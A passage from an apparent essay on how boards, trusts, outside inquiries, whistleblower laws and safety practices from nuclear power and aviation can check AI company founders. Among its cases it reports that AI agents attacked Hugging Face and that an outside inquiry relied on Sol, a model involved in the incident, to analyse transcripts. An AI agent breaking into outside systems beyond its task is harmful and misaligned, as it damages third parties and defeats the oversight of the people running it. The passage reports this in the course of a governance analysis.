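Anthropic's trust has used its power to appoint directors. Anthropic announced that the trust's choice of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, gave its appointees a majority of the seven board seats. The trust can also remove the directors it elects, and a board majority could in principle dismiss Amodei. But neither the trust nor its directors are publicly known to have overruled him. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, the trust didn't publicly object. The trustees may have agreed with the change or improved it in private.

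Anthropic's planned public share sale will strengthen the founders' position. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one new share that carries 50.1% of the vote on everything except the trust's directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most of the co-founders can't agree how to use the share, it follows the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

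Amodei would therefore apparently need support from three of the other six founders, who include his sister. This limits him more than Holmes was limited at Theranos, where she held nearly all the votes herself. But it limits only individual founders, not the founders as a group, who have worked together for years and tell much the same story about why Anthropic exists.

Under the 2023 terms of Anthropic's trust, a large enough majority of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. If that is right, the trust is weakest when the staff are most devoted to the founders. OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 in much the same way, though its employees had no vote and threatened to leave instead.

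Morley and colleagues call the stockholders' power a failsafe against the trustees, who choose their own successors and could make bad decisions for years if nobody could remove them. But stockholders could also use that power against good trustees who insist on an unpopular delay.

### xAI

xAI has few internal limits to test. It began as a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider the public as well as its shareholders, but gave up that status in 2024 while Musk was attacking OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. It then became part of SpaceX, which he also controls. No director or committee is known to have stopped him from releasing a version of Grok.

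Governments have had more success. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 over its sexualized images of real people, and British regulators opened an investigation. Within days, xAI stopped Grok from making such images, despite Musk's complaints about censorship. The company seems to have reversed course against Musk's wishes, but only after users had already made the images. App stores and advertisers may also have influenced the decision.

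### Inquiries that companies commission

After Altman's return in 2023, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his dismissal, and two of the new directors oversaw the work. OpenAI said in March 2024 that the firm had examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In its summary of the review, OpenAI cleared Altman to stay and said that the old board had acted within its authority when it fired him because it no longer trusted him. It also said that the dispute hadn't been about product safety. Altman rejoined the board the day OpenAI released the summary.

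The review may have been thorough, but without a written report, outsiders can't check its conclusions against the evidence, and a later director who hears a similar complaint can't look up what the firm found. Cruise also paid for its review by Quinn Emanuel, but it published the firm's findings about the failures of Cruise's leaders. Vogt had already resigned, which probably made publication easier.

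The August 2026 inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in was more open. Its three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a long report under their own names. They accepted no fee, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then had them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, too many to read, so they relied on AI for much of the analysis. Jackson and Ford add that this AI was Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, and that the researchers never got access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents.

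OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between June 26 and July 13, which left out the team that noticed strange activity in late May. OpenAI also excluded its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. The researchers could therefore explain why agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why managers had missed or refused earlier warnings, which matters more for safety culture.

OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from the report, although METR says that, except where the report notes it, nothing important to the conclusions was removed. The researchers admitted that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and editing choices. They stand by their findings, but investigators who rely on invitations are in a weaker position than those who can demand access.

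Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work under standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a friendly auditor, be able to widen their inquiry when they find something new, and wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. Neither the law firm's review nor METR's inquiry met all these conditions. No public evidence shows that either one changed a decision against Altman's wishes, though METR's requests led OpenAI to share more data than it first offered.

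Officials with legal powers have since started their own inquiries, in which OpenAI and Anthropic can't choose the dates under review. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies.

### Legal protection for staff

All these overseers depend on someone telling them what to look for. At Theranos, Erika Cheung's complaints to her managers achieved nothing. After she left, she wrote to the federal agency that regulates laboratories. Its inspectors found the dangerous practices, and the agency later barred Holmes for two years from running a laboratory. Cheung's letter worked because the law already set standards for blood tests and gave the agency power to enforce them.

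David Lochridge's complaint about OceanGate did not limit its founder's power, and he dropped it after the company sued him. Coast Guard investigators later called the slow handling of his case a missed opportunity for the government to step in. A right to complain does little good if the company can ruin the person complaining before the agency acts.

AI employees had few rights of this kind until recently. Three measures address this.

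| | California's SB 53 | European Union rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses and failures to deal with serious dangers from AI |
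| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act | The company or the authorities; the public in limited cases | Regulators, Congress or managers |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Introduced in May 2025; not passed that year |

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who thinks a chatbot is harming teenagers one at a time would have to rely on other laws for whistleblower protection. A salesperson who learns of a catastrophic risk would too, because assessing such risks isn't part of the job.

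The law's most useful provision for a founder-led company may be its requirement for an internal reporting channel. Large developers must let covered staff report dangers anonymously, give each person who reports a monthly update, and share the reports with directors and senior officers every quarter. If a report accuses one of those leaders of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to show it to that person. This gives directors a source of information that an admired chief executive doesn't control. But directors can still read a report and do nothing, and the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring had already reached top executives without such a channel.

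The list of recipients also doesn't include journalists or independent evaluators such as METR, so SB 53 probably wouldn't protect the conversations for which Korbak believes OpenAI fired him. The EU rules do allow people to go public in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

Nobody can yet say how well California's SB 53 works, because staff make their reports under it in confidence and the state's first annual summary isn't due until 2027. If that summary shows no reports, it could mean that staff didn't trust the law.

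### What nuclear power and aviation add

Besides the layers of backup Robinson wants AI companies to copy, these industries have three practices that would make it easier to contradict an admired boss.

One limit is to give the people who check safety some independence from the people who set the schedule. American nuclear rules require quality inspectors to have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule", and a government regulator can close a plant. In 1987 the regulator shut down Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, after finding that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. An industry safety body then wrote a scathing assessment of the utility's management, and the chairman and president both left the following year. Neither was a founder, but few AI chief executives have faced anything comparable.

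The US Navy has perhaps the best record. It lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, the last of them the *Thresher*, with 129 people aboard. It then created SUBSAFE, a certification program in which separate engineering and safety authorities must approve critical work, and even a popular program manager can't overrule them. The Navy has not lost a certified submarine since. Better ships and training must explain some of this, and the Navy can wait for certification more easily than a company racing its competitors can.

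The second practice is protected reporting. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake and told their employer, which warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting program, but pilots hesitated to confess errors to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. It removes names before sharing them, and pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoid a penalty.

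An AI company could set up a program like NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, and it could collect reports from employees who would never blow the whistle. Describing a test that nearly went wrong feels less disloyal than accusing the founder of recklessness, and the founder wouldn't learn who wrote the report. Pilots, controllers and others have sent NASA more than two million reports, which shows that they trust the program, but it's harder to show that it prevents accidents.

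The last practice, a right to stop work, is the one most likely to fail when people admire the person in charge. In March 1977 a KLM captain began his takeoff in fog on Tenerife while a Pan Am plane was still on the runway. He was KLM's chief instructor on that type of aircraft and appeared in the airline's advertisements. When his flight engineer asked whether the other plane was clear, the captain said it was, and nobody pressed the point. The crash killed 583 people.

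Airlines have trained junior crew to challenge captains, and captains to welcome being challenged. In 2001 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this training and found that crews liked it and often behaved better in simulators, but its effect on safety was unclear. Crew members at a European airline whom Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote surveyed in 2012 still spoke up in only about half of the situations where they thought they should. The survey covered 1,751 people.

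U.S. airlines have another rule that takes less courage to use. The captain and a dispatcher on the ground must both agree that a flight can depart safely, so the dispatcher can stop it by withholding consent, without confronting the pilots. An AI company could likewise require a second signature for every launch, from someone the founder can't fire. OpenAI's safety committee is the nearest equivalent, if it would actually refuse to sign.
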